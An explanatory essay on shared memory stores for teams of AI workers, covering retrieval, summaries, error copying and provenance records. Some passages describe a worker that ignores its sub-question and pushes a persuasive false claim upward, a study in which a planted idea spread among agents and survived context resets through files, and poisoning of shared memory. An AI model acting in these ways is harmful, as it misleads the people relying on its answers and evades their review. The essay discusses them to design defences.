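Search is an easier problem because the worker has already decided to look, and the software only has to rank the entries. It works well when the query resembles the entry. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the two don't resemble each other. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds, so a search for macarons doesn't find the allergy.

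The test had 125 tasks like this. A language model given the fact answered 84 percent correctly. When a memory system had to find the fact first, the best of six systems got 14.4 percent. The systems could recall up to 100 percent of the same facts when asked directly, so storage wasn't the problem. Li and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by discarding 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the query looked too much like the fact. Still, the staffing worker's search for "nurse shortage spring" would be a hard case of this kind.

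*MemAudit* (2026) also found that evidence was often in an agent's memory but the agent's normal search didn't find it. The paper compared what the system retrieved with what a full read of the store showed. A parent could do the same for a few past jobs to learn whether its workers were failing to record information or failing to find it.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) gives figures for more ordinary searches of Cairn, a shared record of AI agents' experiences with 218 tools and data sources. The test used descriptions of 894 past tasks as queries and checked whether the search found the tool the agent had used. The right tool came first 36 percent of the time and was in the top five 65 percent of the time. For tools with mostly bad reports, the top-five figure was only 34 percent, because reports of failure tended to be worded less like the task descriptions.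 The staffing worker's observation that infections also jumped in fully staffed wards is a negative finding too, so it might be similarly hard to find.

A worker who can't find an entry can post a question for another to answer. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how much this helps. One agent had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no repair decisions, and another had the error code to look up. With 64 decisions, if the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send on the order of 64 bits to be sure of including the right decision. If the other agent first asks by sending the code, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1.

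With messages limited to 64 tokens, the reader got the right answer in all 100 cases when it asked the manual's holder first, compared with 74 when the holder had to choose what to send without knowing the question. Asking first had no advantage once the holder compressed the manual to fit in one message. With a manual of 1,024 decisions, the reader received the complete table but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong until the researchers gave it much more room to reason.

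The hospital's store holds open questions, such as "What share of true infections does each test catch?", that a worker can answer without reading anything else. But someone has to think of each question, and the staffing worker, who had a good theory about nurses, had no reason to ask about laboratory tests.

### Room for 40 entries out of 200

Suppose a worker can spare 4,000 tokens for reading the 20,000-token store from the earlier example. It can read 40 of the 200 entries. If only one entry matters and the worker chooses at random, it will miss that entry 80 percent of the time.

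Now suppose the store has a search function as good as Cairn's, which puts the right entry in the top five 65 percent of the time. The worker reads those five, then spends its remaining 3,500 tokens on 35 of the other 195 entries, chosen at random. The chance that both attempts miss the entry is 0.35 × 160/195, or 29 percent.

A worker could also choose entries from an index of titles. At ten tokens per title, reading all 200 takes 2,000 tokens and leaves enough for 20 entries. If the titles are good enough for the worker to include the right entry in its 20 choices 90 percent of the time, it misses the entry 10 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the chance that three workers all find the entry, assuming their chances are independent. It uses three workers because three siblings needed to know about the March test.

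| How the worker chooses | Entries read | Chance of missing the entry | Chance that all three workers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 80% | 1% |
| Search with a 65% hit rate, then at random | 40 | 29% | 36% |
| Search with a 34% hit rate, then at random | 40 | 54% | 10% |
| Index with a 90% hit rate | 20 | 10% | 73% |
| Index with uninformative titles | 20 | 90% | 0.1% |

An index with bad titles is worse than none, because the worker uses half its allowance reading them and learns nothing. The titles have to produce a hit rate above 20 percent just to match random reading. The worker who writes the title has a lot of influence over who finds the entry. "Laboratory notice, 3 March" would mean little to the staffing worker, while "New test from March finds more infections" might make it stop and read. In practice, the three workers' chances of finding the entry wouldn't be independent,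 since a bad title would probably mislead all of them.

### Appointing an editor

Some relay players spent their turns tidying the notes, and a parent can assign this job to one worker. An editor who reads the whole store and writes a 2,000-token summary needs five times the allowance of the worker in the budget above. But 20 workers can then read the summary using 40,000 tokens in total, instead of the 400,000 they would use if each read the whole store.

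The summary has room for ten tokens per entry, or for 20 entries in full and nothing from the other 180. The editor must choose what to leave out without knowing what each worker will need, which was also the parent's problem in the strict tree. On the first day at the hospital, an editor would probably include the jump in infections and the two theories about its cause, but might well leave out the laboratory's notice as an administrative detail.

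Automatic summaries often lose such details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which programs that condensed an agent's working notes kept on average only 17 percent of the user's constraints. A separate step that first copied out the constraints preserved most of them. On a set of programming tasks, replacing old material with placeholders worked as well as summarising it and cost less. The paper therefore attributes the loss of constraints to rewriting the text rather than to shortening it.

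Repeated rewriting adds further errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that each round could drop useful details and introduce rules that the original experiences didn't support. On a simulated shopping task, the condensed memory became less useful as it covered more experiences, while the raw records remained useful. A summary can also lose the qualification that made a claim true. If "recorded infections rose by 30 percent" became "infections rose by 30 percent", a reader of the summary would have no reason to consider the test.

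The notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment worked better, probably because the successor had the actual files and was told to check the notes against them. An editor of a shared store can offer something similar by linking each line of the summary to its entry and writing each new edition from the entries instead of from the last edition.

The editor can also keep a few important entries always visible to every worker. Li and colleagues tried this with a simple profile of the user that the model always saw, and the share of correct answers rose to 68.8 percent. In the hospital, the March test would be a good candidate once somebody had recognised that it mattered. Ten such entries would take up a quarter of each worker's 4,000 tokens, so the list has to stay short.

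### Letting entries expire

Deleting old entries helps a worker find the one it needs only if the choice of what to delete is better than chance. Suppose the store deletes half of its 200 entries. A worker that reads 40 of the remaining 100 at random finds the needed entry 40 percent of the time, provided that entry was kept. If the deletion was random, the entry was kept half the time, so the overall chance is 20 percent, the same as before the deletion.

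An entry's age is a poor guide to whether it should be removed. The entry about the March test stays true all year, and Hearsay-II eventually needed the word "any", which had been on its blackboard since early in the search. An entry that someone has corrected is a much better candidate for removal. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memories only grew did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the answers accurate. If the hospital's store contained an entry with "May" and a correction with "March", a worker whose search returned only the older entry would be worse off than one who found neither.

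To withdraw an entry automatically, the store has to detect the contradiction. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a memory service that marks outdated entries as inactive. Tests showed that MemClaw could discard a new entry as a duplicate before checking whether the entry contradicted an old one, because it removed duplicates immediately but looked for contradictions later. A correction is especially likely to look like a duplicate. For example, "The new test came into use in March" differs by one word from the entry it replaces.

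### Passing a text without reading it

The pointers in Ought's question trees take almost no room until a worker opens them. Ought thought they were probably the most important technical detail of the system. Without them, a worker couldn't delegate writing an essay, because the finished text would be too long to send back. Ought built them into Mosaic.

In Ought's *Patchwork*, a simpler program for the same kind of work, a closed pointer appears as a label such as $12. A worker can put the label into a sub-question without seeing the text behind it, or type "unlock $12" to display the text. A label can also stand for an answer that nobody has written yet, so a worker can ask three questions in a row, each using the answer to the one before, and wait only when opening the last answer.

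Pointers can also divide up a long text. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests storing a book as a chain, so that a worker sees a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In the hospital, the entry about the March test could be 100 tokens long with a pointer to the full laboratory notice. The staffing worker would open the notice only if it needed to check the entry or find the exact date.

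The worker still has to decide whether to open a pointer based on what is visible outside it. A bare label such as $12 doesn't help, and a short description has the same weaknesses as a title in an index. The text behind the pointer may also be useless. In an example from Ought, a worker passes on an answer without reading it and ends up asking, "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

Work can also be slow when each worker sees only a small part of it. In Ought's early experiments with Mosaic, most of which gave people 90 seconds per workspace, reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much text each workspace could receive and send, for instance to 400 characters.

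Correcting the text behind a pointer causes another problem, because two workers who open it on different days may read different versions without knowing it. Ought preferred to keep the text fixed, because a change could affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent. But then a correction needs a new pointer, and workers who hold the old one will keep using the old version. For workspaces that people can revise, Ought suggested marking any work that depends on a changed answer as stale, so that someone will go back to it. This requires a record of who relied on what, and Patchwork couldn't recover which pointers a worker had opened.

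## Keeping errors and early agreement from spreading

Workers who read one another's entries also pick up one another's mistakes. Suppose the first hypothesis in the hospital's store is that the nursing shortage caused the problem, and four other workers read it before forming their own views. They may build on it as though it were established and stop looking for other explanations, which can do harm even if the shortage turns out to be part of the answer.

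### What copying costs

Suppose five workers answer the same yes-or-no question without contact, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority is right 84 percent of the time. If the last four workers copy the first, the majority is right only when the first worker is, which is 70 percent of the time.

Two copied votes are enough to lose the benefit of a majority vote among five workers. If one worker copies the first, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If two do, three of the five votes come from one worker's judgement, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single worker.

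Copying also makes agreement misleading. Five independent workers all agree only about 17 percent of the time, but when they do, they are right almost 99 percent of the time. Five entries that repeat one worker's answer always agree, but they are right only 70 percent of the time. A parent that sees five matching entries can't tell whether the workers reached the answer independently or copied it.

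This arithmetic assumes that a worker who reads an entry copies the answer without adding anything. A good reader might instead correct the entry or combine it with another fact, and do better than 70 percent. Three experiments on people suggest when that happens.

### People who could see earlier attempts

In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Little, Chilton and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk three kinds of job. For every job, some worked in a chain, where each saw what earlier workers had done, and others worked alone.

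Sharing helped most with describing photographs. Each chain had six people, and each person started from the best description so far. Across 30 photographs, the chains' final descriptions averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the best descriptions by people working alone. The chains' descriptions were about 40 percent longer, and the extra length accounted for the whole difference in ratings. People were adding facts, which is the easiest case for a shared store.

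For inventing company names, the chains scored slightly higher on average than people working alone, 6.4 against 6.2, but people working alone came up with the best name for four of the six companies. For an online chat company, the first person in the chain used the word "chat" in all five suggestions, and so did the next two people. People working alone used it three times in the 15 corresponding suggestions.

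The last job was to read badly blurred text. Each of 12 passages went to a chain of 16 people, who saw the latest guess for every word, and to 16 people working alone. Taking the most common guess for each word gave 65 percent accuracy for the chains and 62 percent for the people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. In one chain, a passage that began "Please do not touch anything in this house" had turned into an offer of help, starting "Please do ask", by the eighth person. The next eight people changed almost nothing, and the final version had 30 percent of the words right. Several people working alone had read the passage almost perfectly.

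The wrong words in that chain made sense together, so each one seemed to confirm the others. A worker on another passage complained that "it's hard to see anything else but the words already there". Something similar may have helped keep the faulty line of code in place through 41 players in Ought's relay.

### A contest with and without sharing

Sharing produced the best result in a programming contest that Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran and described in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. On the contest platform TopCoder, 733 people signed up to write a program that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The researchers split them at random into three groups of similar skill. Members of one group could not see anyone else's code during the two-week contest. Members of another could see all of their group's submissions immediately. A mixed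 group worked without sharing for a week and then shared everything.

| | No sharing | Sharing in week two | Sharing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Combinations of techniques tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Constant sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the group without sharing. This happened even though half of the sharing group's prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. The group also tried fewer approaches, and its members' scores tended to rise together as they improved the same promising programs. Yet it got the highest score with less than a third of the submissions.

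Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting the same gain elsewhere, and each rule was tried with only one group. The contest also scored every submission with an automatic test, which most shared stores lack, so a bad program couldn't spread just because it looked convincing. The people reading blurred text had no such test. The Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that studies innovation policy, concludes from the contest that early sharing is probably more useful when an effective approach already exists. When none does, it may be better to wait before sharing, so that people try a wider range of ideas.

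### Looking every third round

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people could see each other's routes. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities, and each person submitted a route in each of 17 rounds.

| When people saw the others' routes | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Average number of different routes tried |
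|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The groups that looked every third round found the shortest route about as often as those that never looked (48.3 versus 44.1 percent, a gap that could be chance). Their average route was as good as that of the groups that looked every round, and better than that of the groups that never looked. Looking occasionally therefore kept most of the variety while letting people with poor routes learn from better ones.

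Even the person with the best route in a group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break from looking. Those routes were worse overall but contained correct stretches that the best route lacked. When people looked every round, their routes became similar, so they had fewer such stretches to offer.

In a further test, Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. All three kinds of group then tried at least 20 percent fewer routes, and their success rates converged at 38 to 39 percent. This complicates the design of a store, which has to keep old answers so that someone can review them. But it doesn't have to show every worker the current best answer at every step.

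### Language models that make the same mistake

AI workers may share a mistake before they have read any entries, whereas two people with different training often make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

Voting then helps much less than in the calculation for five workers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from giving weaker models a vote. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and the vote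 could not identify which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 30 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 9 percent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 15 percent do. If one checker copies the other, the correlation is 1 and 30 percent get past both.

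Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that having a model from a different family check the work did little to change how often both models accepted a false claim. With one method of reading judgements from a model's internal activity, that rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, while the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another method, the rate rose slightly. A parent choosing a checker should probably give more weight to the checker's error rate than to who built it.

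### False entries and lost alternatives in agent teams

Models already share some errors, and a shared store also lets them copy errors from one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents for six rounds. Each agent read its own sources and the shared store, then proposed claims, and a rule determined which claims to admit. Afterwards, another agent answered a question using only the store. When the store held a false claim that nothing contradicted, that agent repeated it 97 to 99 percent of the time. Because the agent had no other information, the result is little evidence about whether models are gullible, but it does show how much depends on someone contesting a false entry.

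One possible rule is to admit a claim only if two independent sources support it, counting near-identical copies as one. Across four families of models, rules like this admitted 12 to 31 percent of the false claims and only 5 to 13 percent of the true ones. They would also have excluded the March test, whose only source was the laboratory's notice.

Another rule admitted recent claims from authoritative sources if nothing contradicted them. With this rule, the final answer was false 6 to 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 47 percent for the other rules that still let the agent answer most questions. But the rule relies on each claim's source-type label, so a reworded false claim with an authoritative label could get through. None of the practical rules reliably stopped all three kinds of copies (exact, reworded and mislabelled).

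*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that adopt an error stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds. The hospital's parent could roughly measure how far an error has spread by counting how many current answers depend on an entry that nobody has checked.

Agents also lose alternatives quickly when they read one another's work. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave 11 optimisation tasks to teams of models from three developers. Different models were best at different tasks, but when they read one another's complete solutions, their answers became more alike within one round. Teams of different models did worse after this exchange than when they worked independently. They avoided the loss when each model proposed a solution without seeing the others, and another model then combined all the proposals. The models date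 from 2024 and 2025, and the advantage of mixing them depended heavily on one task. Still, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in generating ideas, where larger groups and denser communication made agents settle too early.

### Facts that only one worker holds

Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everybody already knows, so workers should not simply share less. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments on human groups in which the facts needed for the right decision were scattered among the members. The groups spent much more time on facts they had in common than on facts only one person knew, and they chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

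Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that one destination has hotels ready and another has shelter and volunteers. Only one knows that the water level of the river is just below the bridge on the way to the hotels, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Two more facts, each known to only one agent, rule out the tunnel to the shelter. The right choice is a hill that looks like the worst option based on the facts all four agents know.

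Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time. The researchers then tried several ways of getting the facts out on 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
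| Agents state key facts and a doubt about the favourite, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they failed to mention the facts they held or ask what the others knew. Making agents disclose everything first is close to requiring each worker to fill in its part of a store before any discussion starts. Full disclosure worked well in the evacuation task partly because each agent held only eight facts, so there was little to read. A worker facing 200 entries would still have to choose which to open.

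Direct messages wouldn't necessarily do better, because an agent has to pick the right agent to ask. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested groups of agents in which only some had the information needed to answer a question. When agents chose whom to consult, they often settled on a single peer and did worse than if they had chosen at random.

### Whether persuasive claims beat true ones

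The alignment researcher John Wentworth, a critic of splitting problems among many workers, has a more general worry about schemes like HCH. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores its sub-question and replies that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else, followed by a gripping argument. If the worker's parent is convinced, it passes the argument up to its own parent, and the same thing can happen at each level. Whether the argument reaches the top depends on how persuasive it is, and true claims aren't always the most persuasive.

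In an invented example, a sound claim has a 50 percent chance of passing each of a tree's five levels, and a gripping but false one has an 80 percent chance. About 3 percent of the sound claims reach the top, and about 33 percent of the false ones do. Even if the workers produce ten sound claims for every false one, roughly half of the claims that reach the top are false. A larger tree makes this worse, because the false claims that get through are the most persuasive of a very large number.

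One reply is that organisations of people suffer from this because their members have competing interests, while every worker in HCH is a copy of the same well-meaning person. That probably reduces deliberate distortion, but misleading answers can still spread without it. A worker who leaves out an awkward piece of evidence, perhaps without noticing, makes its answer more convincing and so more likely to spread. A stronger reply is that regular tests against the world would eliminate many persuasive mistakes. The hospital can ask the laboratory when the new test arrived, but a tree of workers who only think and write has less to check its claims against.

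A shared store makes part of this problem worse because a claim reaches every reader as soon as somebody posts it. In a tree, the claim has to pass through several parents to reach a distant branch, and any of them might stop it. Workers with little room for reading choose entries by title, so they are more likely to read an entry with an alarming title than one with a dull title. If several workers repeat the claim, it also starts to look well supported.

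But a tree also hides the evidence that would defeat a persuasive claim, because whatever a parent leaves out doesn't reach the next level. In a store, the person who knows about the laboratory can see the claim about nurses and attach an objection. A reviewer can still examine the claim's sources and the entries that lost out to it. So persuasive errors probably spread faster in a store but are easier to catch, provided that somebody is responsible for checking and that objections appear wherever the claim does. The results from the team of six agents suggest that without those two conditions, a store would mostly just spread errors faster.

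In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers gave one agent an idea designed to spread, and the agent persuaded others to adopt it through ordinary messages. Some wrote the idea into files, so it survived when the agents' contexts were reset. The idea did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about such ideas. Because the researchers planted the idea, the experiment doesn't show how often such ideas would arise on their own.

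Someone could also deliberately add false or manipulative entries to a store. *Always-On Agents* cites research in which harmful content spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories. The general defences are to limit who can write to the store, record where each entry came from, and have workers assess entries as claims rather than follow them as instructions.

### Writing before reading

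The simplest protection against copying is to make each worker post its own findings before it can read anyone else's. When several workers answer the same question, the parent should count only these first entries as votes, because later entries, even if they are better, aren't independent.

Hiding everything would recreate the original problem, though, because the staffing worker needs to hear about the March test early. A reasonable compromise is to show observations immediately and hold back hypotheses until every worker has posted one. After that, the store could reveal new hypotheses at intervals, as in the experiment with routes. The staffing worker would then learn that the test had changed without also learning which explanation the other workers favoured. None of the experiments tested this split. Ann and colleagues suggest that sharing scores, descriptions of methods or reasons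 for failure might preserve more independence than sharing full solutions, but they didn't test this either. The compromise also wouldn't stop a false observation, such as the wrong month for the test, from spreading.

The hospital's store keeps rival hypotheses side by side, and it should also show them together once they are open to everyone. Little and colleagues suggest displaying several guesses for a blurred word instead of only the latest, or hiding some guesses at random so that new people make their own. They also suggest starting several chains and continuing only the best one. Showing rival hypotheses takes up reading space, but the leaders in the route experiment benefited from seeing routes that were worse than their own.

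### Checkers who can't edit

A checker should be able to attach an objection to an entry but not to change the entry. If the checker rewrote a claim, it would be approving its own wording, and it would be hard to see what the original author had got wrong. The checker may also be mistaken. In some of the optimisation tasks that Ann and colleagues used, where answers varied in quality by degrees, the first round of criticism made solutions worse in 17 of 30 runs.

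Criticism worked much better when the fault was easy to find. When the task was to choose valuable items without going over a weight limit, debates among different models produced a valid answer in all 10 runs, while debates among copies of one model did so in 2. Another task was to choose a set of numbers in which no three were evenly spaced, where a bad trio is hard to spot among all the combinations. On this task, different models produced no valid answers in 10 runs, while copies of one model produced 6.

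A parent should ask for narrow checks, such as "Does the laboratory's notice give March as the month?", which direct the checker to the original document. If the parent asks "Is the nursing hypothesis right?", the checker may answer with a general opinion formed by reading the same entries as everyone else.

Software can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made an error, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. This check misses the error when a model confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is how a model trained to be consistent will make most of its errors.

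### Withdrawing an entry and everything built on it

Some false entries will get past every check, so the store also needs a way to undo them, along with any conclusions other workers have drawn from them. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program for doing this, which he called a truth maintenance system.

Doyle's program stores a set of reasons with each belief. A reason is a list of other beliefs that together support it. The program marks a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons currently holds, and "out" if none does. When a belief goes out, the program rechecks every belief whose reasons include it, then the beliefs that depend on those, and so on. It keeps the beliefs that are out, so they can come back if their support returns. A reason can also depend on something being absent. For example, "the counts are comparable" might hold only as long as nobody has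 found a change in the reporting rules.

Suppose the hospital's workers have added several entries to the eight in the earlier example. According to entry 7, the old test caught 70 in 100 infections and the new one catches 91, which would explain the whole 30 percent rise. The laboratory worker then discovers that the manufacturer's figures were for a different version of the test and withdraws entry 7.

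| | Entry | Reasons | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | What share of true infections does each test catch? | Answered by 7 | Open again |
| 8 | Adjust the counts before comparing them with staffing or cleaning | 5 and 7 together | Out |
| 9 | After adjustment, infections did not rise | 2 and 7 together | Out |
| 10 | Infections jumped as much in three fully staffed wards | 2 and the staffing rosters together | In |
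| 11 | The nursing shortage did not cause the rise | 9 alone, or 10 alone | In |
| 12 | The cleaning contractor did not cause the rise | 9 alone | Out |

Entry 11 is still supported by a separate reason that doesn't depend on the test's sensitivity. Entry 12 goes out, although nobody has found new evidence about cleaning. It may still be true, but the store no longer contains a reason to believe it, so somebody has to look at the cleaning records again.

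The laboratory worker then finds the correct figure: the new test catches 77 in 100. The change of test explains a rise of only 10 percent, since 77 is 10 percent more than 70. Recorded infections rose by 30 percent, so true infections rose by about 18 percent (1.30 divided by 1.10). The decision to adjust the counts can be reinstated with the new figure as its reason, but the claim that infections did not rise can't. The cleaning contractor is again a possible explanation, and if the parent has already told the hospital otherwise, it needs to send a correction.

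If two workers each cite the other's entry as support, both entries might stay in the store after their original source is gone. Such loops could easily arise among agents that restate what they read there. Doyle's program avoids this by requiring each belief to have support that doesn't depend on the belief itself.

The method also depends on workers recording their reasons. If the cleaning worker had written "the rise came from the new test" without linking to entry 7 or 9, the withdrawal would have missed it. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, the store logged which entries each agent had retrieved, but not which of them a new claim restated. The researchers had to rely on the agents to declare that, and the declarations were incomplete. A record of everything a worker had read would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag many conclusions that didn't depend on the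 withdrawn entry.

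## Recording contributions so that they can be reviewed

When the laboratory worker withdrew the figures for the new test, the store could find the affected conclusions only because the workers who reached them had recorded their reasons. A reviewer who arrives after the work is finished needs these records even more, since the workers may no longer be there to ask.

### Recorded, attributable, checkable, checked

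Calling a piece of work "on the record" could mean any of four things. An entry is recorded if the store still holds it, attributable if a reader can tell who wrote it, checkable if a reviewer has the material needed to test it, and checked only after somebody has tested it.

An unsigned note on a ward whiteboard, "new test since March", is recorded only until someone wipes the board. If the laboratory worker signs it, readers know whom to ask. If the note cites the laboratory's notice, readers can check it, but it remains unchecked until someone opens the notice and looks for the date.

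The small store that Abrahamsson and colleagues gave to groups of four agents failed at the first step. In the run where two partners worked out 1,326, the other two agents each had a short sum about the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One wrote 52, and the other then replaced it with 77. Entries did not record who wrote them, so when the first agent read back 77, it could not tell where the number came from. It decided that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. Both numbers were right, but for different questions. The researchers could work this out because they had logged every step outside the store.

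SLSA's *Source* sets out similar stages for software teams. At level 1, a team keeps its code in a version control system. Level 2 requires a continuous history that nobody can alter, with tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change and when. At level 3, the organisation enforces its technical rules, and only level 4 requires code review. A team could therefore reach level 3 with code that no second person has read.

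### What a reviewer needs to rerun a step

To rerun a worker's step, a reviewer gives another worker the same task and the same material, then compares the conclusions. The provenance record has to hold everything that went into the step. Suppose the staffing worker read the laboratory's entry while it still gave the wrong month, May. The record for its hypothesis might look like this:

| Field | Record for "A shortage of nurses caused the rise" |
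|---|---|
| Task | "Compare infections with staffing rosters", with the full instructions |
| Author | The staffing worker (for an AI model, also its version and settings) |
| Time | Started Tuesday 9:10, posted Tuesday 11:15 |
| Sources | Staffing rosters for the year, as copied on Monday |
| Read set | Change of test, version 1 (May); jump in infections, version 3 |

The worker reasoned well. Infections jumped in March, so a test that arrived in May couldn't have caused the jump, and the nursing shortage was the best explanation left. Anyone who reran the step with the same versions would probably reach the same conclusion. The reviewer learns that the month needs correcting and that there is nothing wrong with the worker.

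If the record of a contribution leaves out the worker's task, a reviewer can't tell whether the worker made an oversight or followed an instruction. Readers of Wikipedia's edit history have misunderstood its bots, programs that edit pages automatically, for a similar reason. Bots often undo one another's edits, and a paper by Tsvetkova and colleagues took this as a strong sign of conflict. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, from the research lab GroupLens, points out that several routine jobs require bots to do this. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) open their own reply with the story of a bot that wiped out the work of dozens of others in a 20-day rampage, then explain that this is what someone might conclude from the edits alone. The edit history fully recorded who changed what, but it didn't make clear what each bot was for.

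A reviewer can use the times and the read set to distinguish three failures that look identical in a finished answer. The March entry may have appeared after the staffing worker answered, in which case the parent should change the order of work. If the entry was there but the worker never opened it, the store needs better titles or search. If the worker opened it and ignored it, the problem is the worker's judgement.

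The store should keep a fixed copy of each source, because if someone amends a roster on Wednesday, reviewers can no longer see the version the worker used. It should also log reading automatically, because in the experiment on teams of six, agents that had to declare which entries they had used left some out. For people, this log is only a rough guide, since a person can open a page without taking it in.

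A language model may word its answer differently on every run, so the reviewer has to compare conclusions rather than phrasing. Several reruns are more informative than one. If nine out of ten give the nursing shortage as the cause, the original answer was typical for that material. If only one does, either the original was a fluke or something outside the record influenced it. Rerunning works only while the same model is available.

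### A page that shows only its latest version

Now suppose the store is a single page that workers overwrite. By Thursday somebody has changed "May" to "March", and the old month is gone. A reviewer opens the page, sees that a more sensitive test arrived in the same month as the jump in infections, and reads the staffing worker's confident answer about nurses. The worker looks careless, and a rerun with the current page would seem to confirm this by producing a different answer.

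A wiki with a page history keeps the old text. The reviewer can find the version that was live at 11:15 on Tuesday and see that it gave May. But an ordinary page history records only edits, so the reviewer can't tell whether the staffing worker had the page open at 11:15, had read an earlier version at 9:30, or had never looked at it.

When designing its question trees, Ought ran into the related difficulty that workers who edit one workspace in turn, each seeing only the current revision, know less than one person who had watched the whole page develop. Ought's reason to avoid edits with distant effects also applies to any reviewer. When text never changes, a worker's duty is clearly to give the most helpful answer to whoever asked. But a worker who changes a page that others rely on has duties to readers it can't see, and a reviewer would have to judge the change against all of those readers'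 purposes.

An append-only store with numbered versions meets the test with little overhead, since a read set of 40 entries is just 40 names with version numbers. Most of the work comes later, when someone has to read the entries themselves.

### How much a reviewer has to read

In a strict tree, the reviewer of a step with five sub-questions reads 600 tokens, 100 each for the question and the five answers. With a shared store, a worker with the 4,000-token reading allowance from the earlier example may have read 40 entries, and the reviewer has to read them all because any of them could have influenced the worker. Checking 200 steps once each takes 120,000 tokens in the tree and 800,000 with the store, not counting any sources the reviewer opens.

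A reviewer could read only the entries that the worker cites. If each entry cites five earlier ones, three layers of citations contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 entries, or 15,500 tokens to examine for one conclusion. The reviewer would also miss anything the worker had read and left out, such as an inconvenient fact about three fully staffed wards.

A tree in which every worker asks five sub-questions also has 155 answers in its top three layers, so that number alone isn't a disadvantage of the store. But each answer in the tree was written for one question and used by one parent, so several reviewers can each take a branch without overlapping. In a store, chains of entries do overlap. If the 155 links pointed at random into a store of 200 entries, they would reach only about 108 different ones, which saves some reading. The reviewer still has to check all 155 links, because one author may have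 used "recorded infections rose by 30 percent" correctly while another took it to mean that more patients were ill.

Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 155 entries independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one is, though the error may not affect the conclusion.

Work can go wrong as a whole even when every worker acts sensibly on what it sees, so Ought considered letting workers inspect the whole tree of workspaces as data. It suspected that this would be hard for the same reasons that the original problem was hard to divide. If there is too much material for any single worker to take in, the same is true for any single reviewer, and a team of reviewers needs some way to share its findings.

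### Three ways to reduce the reading

The parent can restrict which entries each worker may open. If the staffing worker can open only ten entries, a reviewer knows that nothing else in the store affected its answer and needs to read only 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. But the parent would have the same difficulty as with subscriptions, because access by role would exclude the March entry and access by ward and month would allow nearly everything.

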